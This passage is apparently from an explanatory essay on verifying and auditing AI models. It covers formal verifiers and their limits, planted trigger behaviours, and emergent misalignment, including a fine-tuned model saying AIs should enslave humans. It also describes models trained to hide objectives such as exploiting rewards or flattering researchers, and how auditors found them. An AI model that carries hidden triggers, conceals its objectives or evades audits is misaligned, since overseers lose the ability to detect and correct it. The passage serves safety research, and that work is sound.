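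Agents raise the problem of halting again. Nothing guarantees that a chatbot will end its own answer, so the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly and may have no such limit. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a step counter, or a utility function in which the penalty for continuing grows until no reward could outweigh it. The counter would work whatever the system was disposed to do, but the utility function would work only if the system reliably acted on it, which is the kind of thing the developer wanted to prove.

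### What verifiers can prove

For a bounded network, then, the obstacle is the amount of calculation. In many networks, as in the two-node example, each hidden node computes max(0, ·), a function called a ReLU. Each ReLU gives two cases, so a network with *n* of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time for every network.

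One test set in the 2026 contest illustrates why knowing the weights is not enough. Edoardo Manino started from logical puzzles that ask whether up to 100 yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition on a list. He turned each puzzle into a network with one hidden layer and at most a few hundred hidden nodes, so that an input producing a certain output exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone can read all the network's weights and still be left with a puzzle that has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) candidate solutions.

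Sälzer and colleagues found that the problem can be harder for transformers. When a transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number and the text can be any length, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NEXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for the hardest problems in that class, but they only strongly suspect this for NP-complete problems.

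These results are about the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In principle each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, but their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when it is close and on a collision course. Their proofs cover every combination of speeds and positions in the stated range, which no number of test flights could do. Some of the early checks on these networks took days and others never finished, whereas the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check.

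The largest network in that contest has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. The verifiers have to show that small changes to the pixels cannot change its answer, or find a change that does. The contest also includes two transformers that classify images. Their designers limited them to two and three layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and the resulting models label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Leading language models have billions of weights, and the properties that matter in them are far more complicated than whether a label stays the same.

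Verifiers can fail even on image classifiers trained with verification in mind. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six such networks. It ran out of time on 2,994 questions, about 5 per cent, and on 14 per cent of those about one network. Another network labelled 83.5 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that a correct label would stay correct after any tiny change to the image.

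Two of the contest's networks process language, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether he is talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden nodes classifies the list. To make a test, the designers reworded a sentence several ways, converted all the versions to numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them do not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording might fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

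### Writing the trait down

A verifier also needs the property in mathematical form. That is possible for the aircraft, because distance and speed are numbers and "clear of conflict" is one of five outputs. Sälzer and colleagues give an example for text, in which every word from one list must come immediately before a word from another. "Stops when told" is much harder to formalize, because the verifier would need a definition covering every input in which someone tells the model to stop, including "that'll do for today", the same request in Finnish, and an email from the overseer that the agent opens halfway through a task.

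Melo and colleagues assume that someone can supply the judge function that marks outputs as acceptable, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. A developer could train another network to be the judge, but she could then at best prove that her model always satisfies that judge. Her confidence that the outputs are acceptable would still depend on the judge's reliability, which she would have to test with a finite number of examples. A judge that looks at one output at a time would also miss a model that gradually makes itself indispensable to the payroll, since each step might be acceptable on its own.

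Melo and colleagues would run the judge during use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one, rather than prove anything about the model. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, but the guarantee covers only the filtered service.

Verifiers can have bugs, so they too need to be tested on questions with known answers. Ladner and colleagues point out that nobody generally knows in advance whether a network in the contest has the property in question. If two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept the claim that the property fails only if it comes with an input that shows the failure. If all the verifiers wrongly agree that a property holds, the error may go uncorrected. Two of the test sets avoid this problem by building in known answers. Manino used puzzles whose answers he already knew, and the other set contains networks with hidden counterexamples that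 are hard to find with the usual searches. Safety researchers have tried the same approach with dispositions.

### Planting a trait by training

Suppose a developer trains a model to reply with the single word "marmalade" whenever its input contains the string "QX-71-heron", and to behave as usual otherwise. She can check this disposition almost completely, because a simple program can check for the string and the correct reply without human judgement. If she tries 3,000 varied texts that contain the string and 3,000 that don't, and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts both error rates below 0.1 per cent for texts of that sort. She should also try near misses, such as the string with a letter missing. These tests can't establish that the training had no other effects.

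A researcher can try to make a model kind by training it on thousands of kind replies, but she has no program that recognises kindness in new situations. To find out whether the training worked, she has to run the same kind of test whose reliability she wanted to check.

Training on something narrow can also have broad effects. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The trained model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave people harmful advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers had selected these questions, so 20 per cent is not an estimate for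 ordinary use. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

In another version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write flawed code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A developer who had planted this rule and checked it as carefully as the marmalade rule would have confirmed that the code was flawed with the trigger and sound without it. Unless she asked about something other than code, she would not have discovered that the trigger also changed what the model said about humanity. Knowing every training example would not have revealed this, because none of them mentioned enslaving anyone.

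### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Planted behaviours are still useful for testing people who look for hidden ones. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and to conceal this objective. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent, and the researchers can't repeat the test with people who already know the answer.

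Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and the single model with 56. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learnt from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learnt from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. The models often confessed when asked, so they were then trained not to, half with a milder method and the rest with a stronger one.

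The investigating agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, talks to a model, writes up to 25,000 tokens, and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if another model judges that any of them is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chats with the model | 35.5% |
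| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |
| Petri summaries | Describes conversations in which a separate auditing program probed the model | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Makes the model's answers begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

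The three best tools don't look inside the network. They work because another model writes many varied prompts for the agent, which used the same techniques poorly when it had to write its own. On one version of the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, user sampling exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 runs, because the "users" that the model invented often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and found that the model responded differently.

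Tools that read or alter activations helped in some cases. Five of them together raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learnt from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made hardly any difference on models that had learnt from conversations and received the same milder training, and they did slightly worse than plain chat on both kinds of model with the stronger training. Results differed between groups even though the 14 behaviours were the same, as one would expect if Lewis's point about causal bases holds for models, since the same disposition may leave different traces in a network depending on how the model acquired it. The training against confessing probably matters as well. A tool that researchers have checked on one type of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, or on one that nobody planted. Sheshadri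 and colleagues say that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely.

Honesty steering shows that an internal reading can change a model's behaviour and still mislead. It changed what the models said, but they often admitted to kinds of misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. A different tool, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, did better in one case. It showed features related to AI governance and regulation in a model that had learnt to disparage laws on AI, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. The features gave the agent a lead, which it confirmed by asking the model about policy. Two tools that don't look inside the model found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

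Sheshadri and colleagues, who built these models, also relied on behaviour to check that the planting had worked. They gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had another model score the answers. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did. This is good evidence that the behaviour is there, but 50 scenarios leave most situations untested. The system prompt also told the models that they were PRISM-4, so the scores do not measure how the same weights behave under another name.

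The researchers also left in place any quirks that Llama already had, so an agent can report something true of the model and get no credit because nobody planted it. If an agent misses a planted behaviour that the builder has confirmed, the builder can be sure that the agent overlooked something. If the agent reports a behaviour she didn't plant, she can't dismiss the report by checking her training data, since Betley and colleagues would have found no sign of their model's wider misbehaviour in theirs. She has to run the model to find out what else her training did.
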